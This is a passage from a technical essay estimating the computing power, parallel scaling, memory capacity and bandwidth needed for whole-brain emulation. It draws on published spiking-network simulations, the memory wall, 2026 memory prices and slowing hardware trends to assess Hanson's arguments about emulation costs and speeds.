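If each neuron needed 500 compartments, simulating the neurons would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, more than twice as much as all the synapses in the clock-driven version. Event-driven synapses would then reduce the total by less than a third. Wang and Aimone suggest that learning and realistic branches could eventually make neurons the main use of computing power.

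### Matching a brain's abilities

A much lower figure, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, often appears in discussions of AI. It is the central estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to match what the brain can do, which need not involve emulating its parts.

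The roboticist Hans Moravec made an older estimate that did not require counting the brain's parts or modelling its synapses. He compared the retina with computer vision programs that do similar work, then scaled up to the whole brain and arrived at about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s allows about six operations per second for each of 170 trillion synapses. Event-driven point neurons need close to that, so an emulation could come near this figure if the simplest models turned out to be good enough. The moderately complex scenario needs about 300 times as much, even when it is event-driven. A forecaster who used 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for that scenario would expect the hardware about 17 years too early if computing power per dollar doubled every two years, and about 33 years too early if it doubled every four.

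## How far can the work be divided among processors?

The event-driven total of 3.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would require about 4,600 Nvidia H100 GPUs, which are built for AI, even if each ran at its theoretical peak of 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second. Hanson's argument assumes that an emulation can use that many processors efficiently. Measurements of simulations support this assumption when researchers add processors to run a larger brain, but much less when they add them to run the same brain faster.

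### Why a brain model divides well

Messages between chips can be short because neurons on different chips affect each other only through spikes. One spike from a neuron is much like another, so a message only has to identify which neuron fired and when.

The time spikes take to travel also helps. In a brain model, every synapse has a delay between the sending neuron firing and the receiving neuron responding. If the shortest delay between neurons on different chips is 0.8 milliseconds and the time step is 0.1 milliseconds, a spike on one chip cannot affect another chip for eight steps. Both chips can therefore compute eight steps alone and then exchange all their spikes in one batch. Zenke and Gerstner (2014), in *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers*, ran their own simulator, Auryn, this way. When they tried delays from 0.2 to 20 milliseconds,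 longer delays let the simulation make better use of extra processor cores.

The brain's wiring is also fairly local. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) note that many connections in the cortex run sideways and become rarer over a few hundred micrometres, and that only a limited fraction of neurons reach remote areas. If 20,000 chips shared a 1.4-litre brain equally, each would simulate a block of tissue about four millimetres across, so most of those short connections would stay on one chip.

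### One cycle, step by step

Before a run, software assigns every neuron to a chip. The chip stores the neuron's state and the synapses that bring it input. It also keeps a list of the other chips to which each of its neurons connects. The simulation then repeats this cycle:

1. Each chip adds up the input due to reach each neuron in this time step, updates the neuron's voltage and checks whether it fires.
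2. For every neuron that fired, the chip looks up which other chips have synapses from it, and adds one entry to the outgoing message for each of those chips.
3. The chips exchange messages, either after every step or after a batch of steps.
4. Each receiving chip finds the synapses that belong to the neuron that fired. In NEST GPU, the simulator that Golosio and colleagues work on, a chip has a local stand-in or "image" for each distant neuron that connects to it. It handles an incoming spike as if the image had fired.
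5. The chip adds each synapse's effect to the receiving neuron's queue, at the time step when the delay ends.

Sending one entry per chip rather than one per synapse reduces traffic. A neuron with 2,000 synapses spread over 100 chips needs 100 entries instead of 2,000.

Processors lose time when they exchange spikes. A chip cannot safely start the next batch until it has every spike that could affect it, so the slowest chip holds up all the others. Learning can make this worse. When Zenke and Gerstner switched on plasticity, each spike set off extra calculations, so the workload varied more between processors. On their small cluster, though, the time messages took to cross the network still mattered more than the uneven workload.

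*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured the traffic in a human-sized model. (This group, at Sun Yat-sen University, is separate from Jianfeng Feng's team at Fudan.) The program ran as about 295,000 parallel processes, and the average process sent spikes to about 19,000 others. The average message was only 357 bytes, while network links work near full capacity only with packets of several kilobytes. Sent separately, messages that small would use about 4% of a link's capacity. The load was also uneven, with the largest message about 150 times the average size.

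CerebroSim deals with this by bundling messages that share the next stop on their route. It sends urgent spikes first, then uses spare network capacity to send those not due for many steps, while the processors keep computing. The average delay was about 76 time steps, although the shortest was one. With this method, the whole simulation ran 59% to 262% faster than with standard communication software.

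The same laboratory also tried letting processors run ahead before every spike had arrived. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *OACM*. The program saves each neuron's recent states. If a spike arrives late, the program returns the receiving neuron to the time when the spike was due and recalculates from there. If the recalculation shows that the neuron should not have fired, the program sends an "anti-spike" to cancel the earlier message. All the processors still synchronise, but only once every several steps. On a model of a marmoset's brain running on up to 174 computers, this and other changes to the communication made the program up to 1.4 times as fast as the simulator it was based on. The gain is modest partly because the older simulator could already communicate while it computed.

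### A bigger brain or a faster one

Engineers can use more processors in two ways. In weak scaling, they enlarge the model along with the machine and try to keep the run from taking longer. In strong scaling, they try to run the same model faster.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, limits strong scaling. If a fraction s of the work cannot be divided, n processors speed up the run by a factor of

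S(n) = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

However many processors there are, the speedup never exceeds 1/s.

Suppose one chip takes 100 microseconds to simulate a time step, with 99 spent on computing that can be divided perfectly among chips and one on work that cannot be divided. With 100 chips, the step takes 0.99 + 1 = 1.99 microseconds, so the model runs about 50 times faster. With 1,000 chips it runs about 91 times faster, and with a million it is still slightly less than 100 times faster.

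With a brain that has 100 times as many neurons, each of the 100 chips still has 99 microseconds of computing to do. If the indivisible part stays at one microsecond, the step takes 100 microseconds, as before, but the machine does almost 100 times as much work.

In practice, the indivisible part usually grows with the machine, because more processors have to exchange spikes. Zenke and Gerstner described the run time with the formula

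T = α/n + β⌈log₂ n⌉ + γ(n − 1)/n.

The first term is the computing time, which shrinks as processors are added. The second is the delay in passing messages. An efficient method can send information from all n processors to all the others in about log₂ n rounds, each taking a time β. (The brackets mean rounding up.) The last term is the time to move the spike data. As n grows, the computing term approaches zero but the other two do not, so run time reaches a minimum and then slowly rises.

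Small networks simulated with Auryn on four computers connected by Ethernet had such a floor on their run time. A network of 25,000 neurons never ran more than about five times faster than real time. With 4,000 neurons, spreading the work over the four machines slowed the simulation down. Supercomputers have much faster connections between processors, but the same terms appear in their run times.

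According to *How Amdahl's Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks*, simulators built from conventional processors "surely cannot simulate the whole brain", especially in real time. Amdahl's law alone does not establish this. It limits how much extra processors can speed up a fixed job, but whether that limit falls below real time depends on how many microseconds the indivisible work takes. The paper's claim is about simulations that include learning and development, so human-sized runs without plasticity do not refute it.

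### The largest runs so far

Simulations passed a billion neurons well before anyone attempted a whole human brain. *Real-time million-synapse simulation of rat barrel cortex* describes a run that simulated a billion simple neurons and ten trillion synapses on 65,536 processors of an IBM Blue Gene/P supercomputer. The researchers behind the run thought it pointed the way to real-time simulation of the human cortex, but a later estimate put the power needed at about ten gigawatts. In 2014, Susanne Kunkel and colleagues published a version of the NEST simulator for the biggest supercomputers of the time. Benchmarks with NEST reached about the same size as the Blue Gene run. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Kunkel's work as early evidence that the capacity of the connections between processors was a main bottleneck.

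More recent runs differ greatly in how they use their hardware:

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan human-sized model, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes |
| NEST GPU, macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs |
| NEST GPU, random network, 2025 | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | 1,024 GPUs |
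| CerebroSim human-sized model, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes |

(A node is one of the separate computers that make up a supercomputer.)

The Fudan model ran about 120 times slower than real time. The macaque model ran about 15 times slower than real time, even though it had only about 130,000 neurons on each GPU. Feng and colleagues report that the computing in their CerebroSim scaling tests took about 48 minutes, but not how many seconds of brain activity the runs simulated, so CerebroSim's speed relative to real time is unknown.

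CerebroSim provides the best evidence on scaling. The team enlarged the model and the machine together, going from 144 nodes to 18,432. The largest model was 128 times the size of the smallest but took only about 10% longer to run, an efficiency of 91%, excluding the time to set up and finish. With setup included, efficiency was 77%.

Strong scaling also looked good at first. The whole-brain model, which needs at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory, ran about 3.8 times faster on four times as many nodes, an efficiency of 94%. But a half-brain model ran only about 1.5 times faster when it went from 9,216 nodes to 18,432, because the processors no longer had enough computing to do while messages were in transit. At 18,432 nodes, each node had about 2.3 million neurons. The whole-brain model would get down to that number only on about 37,000 nodes, and LineShine, the supercomputer the team used,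 has 22,680. The 94% efficiency was therefore measured before the whole-brain model reached this limit.

Efficiency depends on the number of nodes as well as the number of neurons on each node. A quarter-brain model on 9,216 nodes had about 2.3 million neurons per node, as did the half-brain model on twice as many nodes, but its efficiency was 90%, compared with 71% for the half-brain model.

CerebroSim does not store each synapse in these human-sized runs. Its synapses never change, and the program can recreate them from a random-number formula whenever it needs them. Golosio and colleagues note that the Fudan model does not store individual synapses either. An emulation of a particular person would have to store them, because no formula could recreate the connections that person's experiences had shaped. The runs are therefore good evidence about exchanging spikes among processors, but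 weaker evidence about handling a real brain's synapses.

In another way, they may make emulation look harder to divide than it is. Golosio and colleagues say that spike communication is the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons. A neuron with many compartments needs far more computing between spikes, so processors have more to do while messages are in transit. The mouse-cortex model on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, used detailed neurons of this kind, with only about 62 per node, compared with 4.7 million in CerebroSim's full run. Feng and colleagues report that the mouse-cortex model's strong scaling extended to more than 150,000 nodes. More detailed emulations would need much more computing, but their work would be easier to divide.

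The next large step may come on JUPITER, a European exascale supercomputer. Golosio and colleagues expect that NEST GPU could simulate 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses there, roughly the scale of the human cortex, while storing every synapse individually. They projected these figures from smaller tests. Their largest run used 1,024 GPUs and simulated about a fortieth as many synapses.

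### How fast could an emulation run?

With a time step of 0.1 milliseconds and no batching, all the chips must synchronise 10,000 times for every second of brain activity. They have 100 microseconds to complete each step if the emulation runs at real time, or 100/N microseconds if it runs at N times real time.

The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition used this budget to estimate a ceiling of about five times real time. It assumed 20,000 H100s, enough to hold the synapses in memory after some compression, with each chip simulating about 4.3 million neurons. At 345 operations per neuron, each step requires about 1.5 billion operations per chip, which take 11 microseconds at the H100's 16-bit peak of about 130 trillion operations a second. The budget at five times real time is 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for synapses and communication, but at ten times real time it is only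 ten microseconds, too little even for the neurons.

The arithmetic is right, but some of the assumptions are generous. With 32-bit numbers, updating the neurons would take about 22 microseconds, which is too long for five times real time. Programs also rarely get near a chip's peak speed. CerebroSim sustained about 1% of its nodes' peak, largely because delivering spikes involves scattered memory access. Neuron updates are more regular and should do better, but at 30% of the 16-bit peak they would take 38 microseconds, and the emulation could not exceed 2.6 times real time. Memory bandwidth is also tight. If neurons fire once a second, each chip has to fetch and update about 850,000 synapses per step, which by the memo's figures would take about 18 microseconds at full memory speed.

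The memo gives no estimate of synchronisation time, but Zenke and Gerstner's formula allows a rough one. A message on LineShine takes at least 1.07 microseconds per network hop. Synchronising 20,000 chips would need 15 rounds of communication, which would take about 16 microseconds if each round took as long as one hop. Adding the 11 microseconds of computing gives 27 microseconds per step, or 3.6 times real time.

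The memo is too pessimistic in two respects, though. It assumes that the chips synchronise at every step, although delays between neurons allow batching, and that the number of chips is fixed, although a rich sponsor could buy more. The table below shows what happens if both assumptions change. It counts only neuron updates at peak speed and the delay in passing messages, so real speeds would be lower.

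| Chips | Computing per step | Speed, synchronising every step | Speed, synchronising every eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 11.4 microseconds | 3.6 × real time | 7.5 × real time |
| 200,000 | 1.1 microseconds | 4.9 × real time | 28 × real time |
| 2 million | 0.1 microseconds | 4.4 × real time | 34 × real time |

Without batching, ten times as many chips bring only a small gain, and a hundred times as many bring an even smaller one. With batches of eight steps, the maximum speed rises to around 30 times real time, but reaching it would be hard because designers would have to keep every pair of neurons with a delay under 0.8 milliseconds on the same chip. With two million chips, each would hold a block of tissue less than a millimetre across, so many short connections would run between chips.

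A reasonable, slightly optimistic upper limit for a machine like the memo's is therefore about five times real-time speed. A much larger machine of the same kind might reach a few tens of times real-time speed. These limits apply to five-compartment neurons on current GPUs. Simpler neurons would reduce the computing but not the delay in passing messages.

The same estimate suggests that message delays would not prevent an emulation from running at human speed. For the Fudan team's 14,012 GPUs, 10,000 synchronisations would take about 0.15 seconds on a network as fast as LineShine's. Their model took 120 seconds to simulate each second, so most of that time must have gone on other things, such as moving large amounts of spike data, waiting for overloaded chips and fetching data from memory. Better software and higher-capacity links could reduce all of these.

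At a million times human speed, which Hanson thinks possible, each 0.1-millisecond step would have to finish in a tenth of a nanosecond. Light travels three centimetres in that time, and a processor running at two billion cycles a second completes only a fifth of a cycle. Some signals could again take longer than one step, because they are also delayed in the brain. A signal that takes ten milliseconds to cross the brain would have ten nanoseconds to cross the machine, long enough for light to travel three metres. Even so, no cluster of general-purpose processors, however large, could run at this speed. The machine would have to be very compact, with dedicated circuits for each neuron, perhaps in some future form of neuromorphic chip (hardware that imitates neurons directly).

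His assumption that cost rises in proportion to speed also fails on clusters like these. In the table, with batching, going from 20,000 chips to 200,000 multiplies the cost by ten but the speed by less than four, so each hour of the emulation's thinking costs about 2.6 times as much. With two million chips, each hour costs about 22 times as much as with 20,000.

The effect of a hardware slowdown therefore depends on what slows. If chips kept getting cheaper but messages still took as long to cross a network, emulation at human speed would be little affected, provided the links could carry enough data. Emulation at much higher speeds would not be possible until a different kind of machine was built.

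## Does an emulation's need for memory match what computers offer?

Each chip added to an emulation brings both memory and computing power, in a ratio the manufacturer chose with other customers in mind. The "matching memory usage" in Hanson's *Slowing Computer Gains* requires keeping each processor's data nearby, but it also requires an emulation to need about as much memory per unit of computation as computers supply. Because his argument covers decades, memory and computation must also keep getting cheaper at similar rates.

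An emulation spread across many chips can keep its data close to the chip that uses it. Whether it needs memory and computation in the proportions that computers offer depends on how programmers write the simulation. In computers, memory has fallen far behind computation over the past 20 years.

### Keeping data close to the processor

Only spikes have to travel between chips, but the distance between memory and processor within each chip still matters. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The processor can do 67 trillion operations a second but can fetch only about 3 trillion bytes a second, so it runs at full speed only if the program does at least about 22 operations for every byte it fetches.

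Brain models do far fewer operations per byte of data moved than an H100 needs to reach its peak speed. In *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models*, Cremonesi and Schürmann (2020) counted the operations and data that three published models needed for one second of brain activity. The simplest point neuron took 230,000 operations, and a neuron with all its branches took 8.5 billion. But the detailed neuron also had far more data to move, so all three models did only 0.1 to 0.3 operations per byte. At the detailed model's rate of 0.27, an H100 would run at about 1% of its peak speed. CerebroSim also sustained about 1% of peak, on different hardware.

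Cremonesi and Schürmann then predicted how the models would run on an 18-core Intel server chip. All three would use more than 90% of the memory bandwidth well before every core was working, and after that extra cores would add almost nothing. Programmers can reduce the problem by having the program advance one neuron by several time steps while its data are in the chip's small, fast cache, then go on to the next, instead of advancing every neuron by one step at a time. The shortest delay between neurons limits how many steps it can take. In one of the three models that delay was a single step, so this reordering gained nothing.

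Reordering also does little for delivering spikes, because the data required are scattered unpredictably through memory, and the processor fetches 64 bytes at a time even when it needs only a few. Cremonesi and Schürmann concluded that fast whole-brain simulations on general-purpose machines would probably not be feasible in the near future. The Fudan team has since simulated as many neurons as the human brain has, but at a small fraction of the brain's speed.

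### How many GPUs one emulation needs

An emulation can run short of computation, memory capacity or memory bandwidth, and each shortage implies a different number of GPUs. For the moderately complex scenario, with clock-driven updates and no long-term learning, the numbers are:

Computation: 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s ÷ 6.7 × 10¹³ per GPU ≈ 209,000 GPUs

Capacity: 2.7 × 10¹⁵ bytes ÷ 8 × 10¹⁰ per GPU ≈ 34,000 GPUs

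Bandwidth: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 16 bytes × 10,000 steps a second ÷ 3 × 10¹² per GPU ≈ 9 million GPUs

The buyer has to pay for enough GPUs to meet the largest of these requirements, and the figure of nine million covers only reading the data, not writing it back. Advancing each neuron eight steps at a time would reduce the number of GPUs needed for bandwidth to about 1.1 million, still five times the number needed for computation.

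An event-driven program needs much less computation. With a learning rule based on spike timing, it takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the peak output of 5,000 H100s. Learning doubles the memory to 32 bytes per synapse, or 5.4 petabytes. Storing the changing values as 16-bit numbers reduces that to 18 bytes, or about 3.1 petabytes, which would fill roughly 40,000 GPUs. But at that precision, the smallest changes in synapse strength could disappear. Keeping the values used for learning at 32 bits would take about 55,000 GPUs.

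Bandwidth is harder to estimate. If neurons fire once a second and each arriving spike fetches 64 bytes, fetching synapse data takes 3,600 GPUs at full memory speed. Scattered fetches are slower. If they run at a tenth to a third of full speed, they need 11,000 to 36,000 GPUs. The program also has to read 20 changing values for every neuron (a voltage and three ion-channel variables in each of five compartments). Reading them at every step would take another 23,000 GPUs, or about 3,000 if the program advances each neuron eight steps at a time.

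| GPUs needed for | Clock-driven, no learning | Event-driven, with learning |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 209,000 | 5,000 |
| Memory capacity | 34,000 | 40,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 9 million | 14,000 to 39,000 |

Relative to its computing power, an H100 has about six times as much memory as the clock-driven program needs, but only an eighth of what the event-driven program needs. In practice the memory shortage is less severe, because programs rarely run at peak speed. If the event-driven program ran at an eighth of the peak, its computation would need 40,000 GPUs, as many as its memory needs.

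The figures in the right-hand column also depend on assumptions about biology. If neurons fired three times a second, providing enough bandwidth could require over 100,000 GPUs. If learning depended on calcium levels that the program had to check 100 times a second, reading those levels would take about 23,000 more GPUs.

Designers could save memory by leaving out the weakest synapses. The 20,000 GPUs assumed in the earlier speed estimates would have enough memory only if designers could leave out about half the synapses, and researchers have not yet validated this approach for detailed brain models.

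Zanichelli and colleagues similarly name memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth, ahead of raw processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for large simulations of mammalian brains. But they are more optimistic about existing machines. They suggest that Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s built by the AI company xAI, was powerful enough for a human emulation at this level of detail, and credit it with over 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Most of that comes from circuits for multiplying dense grids of numbers, and these circuits are of little use for a sparse network of spiking neurons. The remaining circuits supply 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about half of what the clock-driven version needs. However, the cluster's 8 petabytes of memory could hold the event-driven version, even with learning and 32-bit numbers.

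### Comparing the proportions

Dividing memory by computing power gives a figure that applies to both machines and models. The table gives it in gigabytes per trillion FLOP/s.

| Machine or model | Gigabytes per trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Level 5 in the 2008 roadmap | 0.001 |
| Moderately complex scenario, clock-driven | 0.2 |
| H100 GPU | 1.2 |
| El Capitan supercomputer, 2024 | 3.1 |
| Moderately complex scenario, event-driven with learning | 9 |
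| Earth Simulator supercomputer, 2004 | 240 |
| Point neurons, event-driven without learning | 280 to 700 |

Memory is no problem for level 5, the most detailed model in the table. For each unit of computing power, an H100 has about a thousand times as much memory as level 5 would need. At the other extreme, an event-driven emulation with point neurons would fill the memory of 17,500 H100s but use the computing power of fewer than 100. If simple neurons are good enough, memory will account for almost all of the hardware cost.

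The two supercomputers come from a comparison by Zanichelli and colleagues. From the Earth Simulator to El Capitan, processing power grew about 42,400-fold and memory only 540-fold, so memory per unit of computing power halved about every three years. On that trend, a large machine in 2013 would have had about 34 gigabytes per trillion FLOP/s, nearly four times what the event-driven scenario needs, and the ratio would have fallen below that requirement in about 2019. A trend drawn from two machines is thin evidence, but it suggests that Hanson's premise was reasonable when he wrote it and has since become doubtful.

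El Capitan, a supercomputer at a government laboratory, has just over 5.4 petabytes of memory, which is barely enough for one emulation in the event-driven scenario with learning. With 16-bit storage, the emulation would take up less than 60% of that memory. The machine also has about five times the computing power the scenario needs, but it might not be able to fetch the data quickly enough.

### The memory wall

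In 1995, William Wulf and Sally McKee named the growing gap between processor and memory speeds the "memory wall". They argued that both speeds were improving exponentially but at different rates, so the gap would also grow exponentially.

Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, checked the prediction against 20 years of server hardware. Every two years, peak computing power tripled, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold. Over the whole period, computing power grew 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and interconnect bandwidth 30-fold. The memory capacity of a single GPU grew faster than either bandwidth, doubling every two years.

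Computing power has doubled about every 1.3 years, GPU memory capacity every 2, memory bandwidth every 3 and interconnect bandwidth every 4. An emulation limited by memory bandwidth would therefore improve about 2.3 times more slowly than the chips' computing power. That is already slightly worse than the factor of two that Hanson allowed for all future slowdowns, and it arose while Moore's law still held.

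The comparison somewhat exaggerates how far memory has lagged, though. Part of the growth in computing power came from using less precise numbers and from specialised circuits for AI. Gholami and colleagues credit the switch to 16-bit arithmetic with more than a tenfold gain, only some of which an emulation could use. Without a tenfold gain, computing power would have grown about 2.4-fold every two years, and bandwidth would lag by a factor of 1.9 instead of 2.3. The figures also measure performance per chip, not per dollar, and chips have become more expensive.

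The memory wall also limits AI systems. To produce each word, a language model has to read through its stored parameters while doing few operations on each. But because all users share the same parameters, a company can serve many of them with each reading. Emulations of different people can't share readings this way because their synapses differ. Even copies of one person would soon differ as they learned, and their neurons would fire at different times. The memory wall is therefore likely to hold back emulation more than AI, contrary to what Hanson's comparison with other computing would suggest.

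Memory capacity has also become difficult to increase, because makers of DRAM, the standard type of main memory, fit more data on a chip by shrinking the cells that store it, and these are now hard to shrink further. *A Modern Primer on Processing in Memory* (2020) reports that the number of processor cores was doubling every two years but DRAM capacity only every three, and that DRAM's growth was slowing. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) still calls the memory wall a "perennial challenge" and considers 3D integration essential for reducing it.

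### Prices and shortages

Hanson's calculations about slow emulations, which Katja Grace described for AI Impacts in 2015, relied on the prices of memory and computation falling at roughly similar rates, as they had in the past. In 2026 the price of memory rose steeply.

Global DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Shipments had grown only about 4%, so the average price must have risen about 4.5-fold. If the price of DRAM normally halves every three years, in line with the growth in capacity, one year of shortage reversed more than six years of price declines.

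AI data centres caused most of the surge. Han's *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (2026) reported that by June the shortage had spread from HBM to almost every kind of memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated that memory would take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. These companies buy the machines an emulation would run on, and they now spend more on memory than on any other part.

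Memory prices are rising more slowly. TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices to rise another 10% to 15% in the last quarter of 2026 (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026). Its quarterly forecasts for 2027 add up to a further 8% to 31% over the year (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). Counterpoint expected prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027. Supply may take longer to recover, since industry sources said shipments from the leading manufacturers would shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters (Han, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, 2026).

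Memory prices have always fluctuated, so the surge is little guide to the price in 2040. It does show that the prices of computation and memory can diverge quickly when demand shifts. TrendForce expects the newest HBM to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. At that price, the 3.1 petabytes for an event-driven emulation would cost about $75 million to $135 million. For an emulation running at human speed to compete with human workers, the whole machine would have to cost about a million dollars. Even if processors were free, the price of memory would have to halve six or seven times to reach that threshold.

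Cheaper kinds of memory would help only to a limited extent. *AI+HW 2035* recommends keeping the fastest memory close to the processor and adding slower, cheaper tiers, possibly including flash. That works best when a program rarely needs most of its data, but an active brain uses a large share of its synapses every few seconds. Flash also wears out after thousands of writes, and a synapse whose state changes once a second would reach 10,000 writes in under three hours. Designers could use flash for fixed data, such as the list of which neurons connect, but not for values that change with every spike.

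### Running faster to spread the cost

There is a good reply to all this on Hanson's behalf: running an emulation faster takes more computing power but no more memory. Suppose memory costs M per hour of clock time, the computation for one hour of the emulation's experience costs C, and the emulation runs at s times human speed. An hour of experience then costs

M/s + C.

If memory is expensive, an emulation's owner can run it faster and spread the cost of memory over more hours of thought. A firm that needs a thousand hours of work every hour could run a thousand emulations at human speed, or one emulation at a thousand times human speed, which would take a thousandth as much memory.

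Hanson used the same trade-off to work out how slowly an emulation could sensibly run. The limit is a speed of about M/C, at which memory costs as much as computation. Using estimates that AI Impacts collected, he put this limit between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. At that speed, one second of experience would take more than 300 years.

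The result is very different in the event-driven scenario. The emulation would need 40,000 H100 GPUs for memory capacity but only 5,000 for computation at human speed, so the two requirements balance at about eight times human speed. Running it slower than that would not reduce the number of GPUs needed. This result differs from Hanson's by about 11 orders of magnitude, partly because of assumptions about how much computation a brain needs and partly because of the type of storage. His estimate used hard-disk prices as well as memory prices. Disks are far too slow for an emulation at human speed, but at a millionth of that speed a typical synapse would receive a spike only every week or two, and a disk could keep up.

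Bandwidth limits how much faster running can save on today's hardware, because the amount of data to fetch each second rises with speed just as computation does. In the best case in the table of GPU counts, each multiple of human speed uses the bandwidth of 14,000 GPUs. The 40,000 GPUs that hold the emulation could then run it at almost three times human speed, and an hour of experience would cost about a third as much. In the worst case, those GPUs have only just enough bandwidth for human speed, and running faster saves nothing. The earlier estimate of a ceiling of about five times real time assumes that memory works at close to full speed.

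Hanson had much faster emulations in mind, and on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show he gave a best estimate of about 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, $75 million to $135 million of memory would add only as much to the cost of an hour's thought as $75,000 to $135,000 of memory would at human speed. That is well below the million-dollar threshold, so high memory prices would hardly matter. But no cluster of GPUs could run an emulation that fast, so avoiding the memory wall this way would require a different kind of machine.

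Even with such a machine, a fast emulation would save money only on work that didn't keep it waiting. An emulation that had to wait for a laboratory experiment or a human colleague would be idle most of the time but still use all its memory.

### Chips with memory beside the computation

A typical neuromorphic chip has many small cores, each with its own memory for a group of neurons and their synapses. When a spike arrives, the core looks up the affected synapses, updates its neurons and, if any fire, sends short messages to other cores. Most of the chip can stay idle when there are no spikes to process. Because each core reads only from its own memory, each added core increases the total memory bandwidth.

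Storing data in the fast memory built into a core largely removes the bandwidth problem but reduces capacity. This memory usually needs six transistors for each bit, whereas DRAM needs one transistor and a capacitor, so the same area of silicon holds much less data.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, held a million neurons and 256 million synapses, while Hala Point, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has over 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 Hala Points to match the human brain's neurons but about 1,300 to match its 170 trillion synapses, because Hala Point has room for only about 110 synapses per neuron, compared with roughly 2,000 in the brain.

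Neuromorphic chips also tend to use simple neuron models, since Hodgkin–Huxley neurons suit event-driven hardware poorly. The chips are therefore best suited to the simplest emulations, which need the most memory relative to their computation.

Other designs make different compromises. SpiNNaker, which connects simple, low-power processors with a fast network, has run a model with 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. But *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (Cremonesi and Schürmann, 2019), an earlier version of their study, cites an analysis showing that SpiNNaker's memory bandwidth limits how many synaptic values it can fetch at each step, so it can run only some types of synapse model in real time. The Spikey chip represents neurons with analogue circuits and runs about 1,000 times faster than a brain, the speed that Hanson guessed for emulations, but its networks are vastly smaller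 than a brain.

An emulation needs as much memory as DRAM provides, but at distances from the processors closer to those inside a neuromorphic core. Stacking DRAM directly on top of the processors would shorten the distance, and AI companies have their own reasons to pay for it. 3D chips could therefore ease an emulation's shortage of bandwidth, even though Hanson expected them to slow the gains for most software. They would help less with capacity unless the stacked memory also became cheaper per byte.

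## Which hardware gains have slowed, and what limits come next?

The basic parts of computers have improved at very different rates, although Hanson's argument assumes that they keep improving steadily and that only the benefits of using them slow down. Clock speeds stopped rising about 20 years ago, transistors no longer get much cheaper, and energy use per operation falls more slowly than it once did. Computation per dollar has kept growing at about its earlier rate, but mostly for the kind of arithmetic that AI uses.

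### Clock speed

A processor's clock sets how many steps the processor takes each second. Earley (2020) notes in *Engines of Parsimony* that consumer processors have stayed at about 3 to 4 billion cycles a second (3 to 4 gigahertz). Heat keeps them from running faster. Whenever a transistor switches, the chip charges or discharges a short wire, which takes energy proportional to the square of the voltage. For decades, smaller transistors could work at lower voltages, so designers could raise the clock speed without making chips hotter. But a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leak grows exponentially as designers lower the voltage at which the transistor turns on. Voltages now fall only slowly, so raising the clock speed makes the chip hotter.

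Gains in the largest computers slowed later. Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, report that supercomputers on the TOP500 list became about 460 times faster per decade until 2013, and only about 28 times after that. (CMOS is the standard type of transistor circuit.) The doubling time rose from about 1.1 years to 2.1. They suggest that designers had run out of other ways to make up for flat clock speeds. Programs for these machines were already parallel, so the difficulty of converting serial software doesn't explain the slowdown, which would also have affected a brain emulation.

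### Density and cost of transistors

Transistor density kept growing after clock speeds stalled, but industry forecasts now show it flattening. An H100 GPU has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon, about 98 million per square millimetre. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a 2022 industry roadmap in which the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. If the spacing shrank equally in both directions, density would rise 1.6-fold in 15 years, compared with 64-fold if it doubled every two and a half years, which is close to the historical pace.

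According to Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law*, cost per transistor began to level off in 2011, when manufacturers adopted a more complicated transistor that stands on its side. The most advanced factories now cost more than $10 billion each, and the research effort behind Moore's law grew roughly eightfold between 1995 and 2015.

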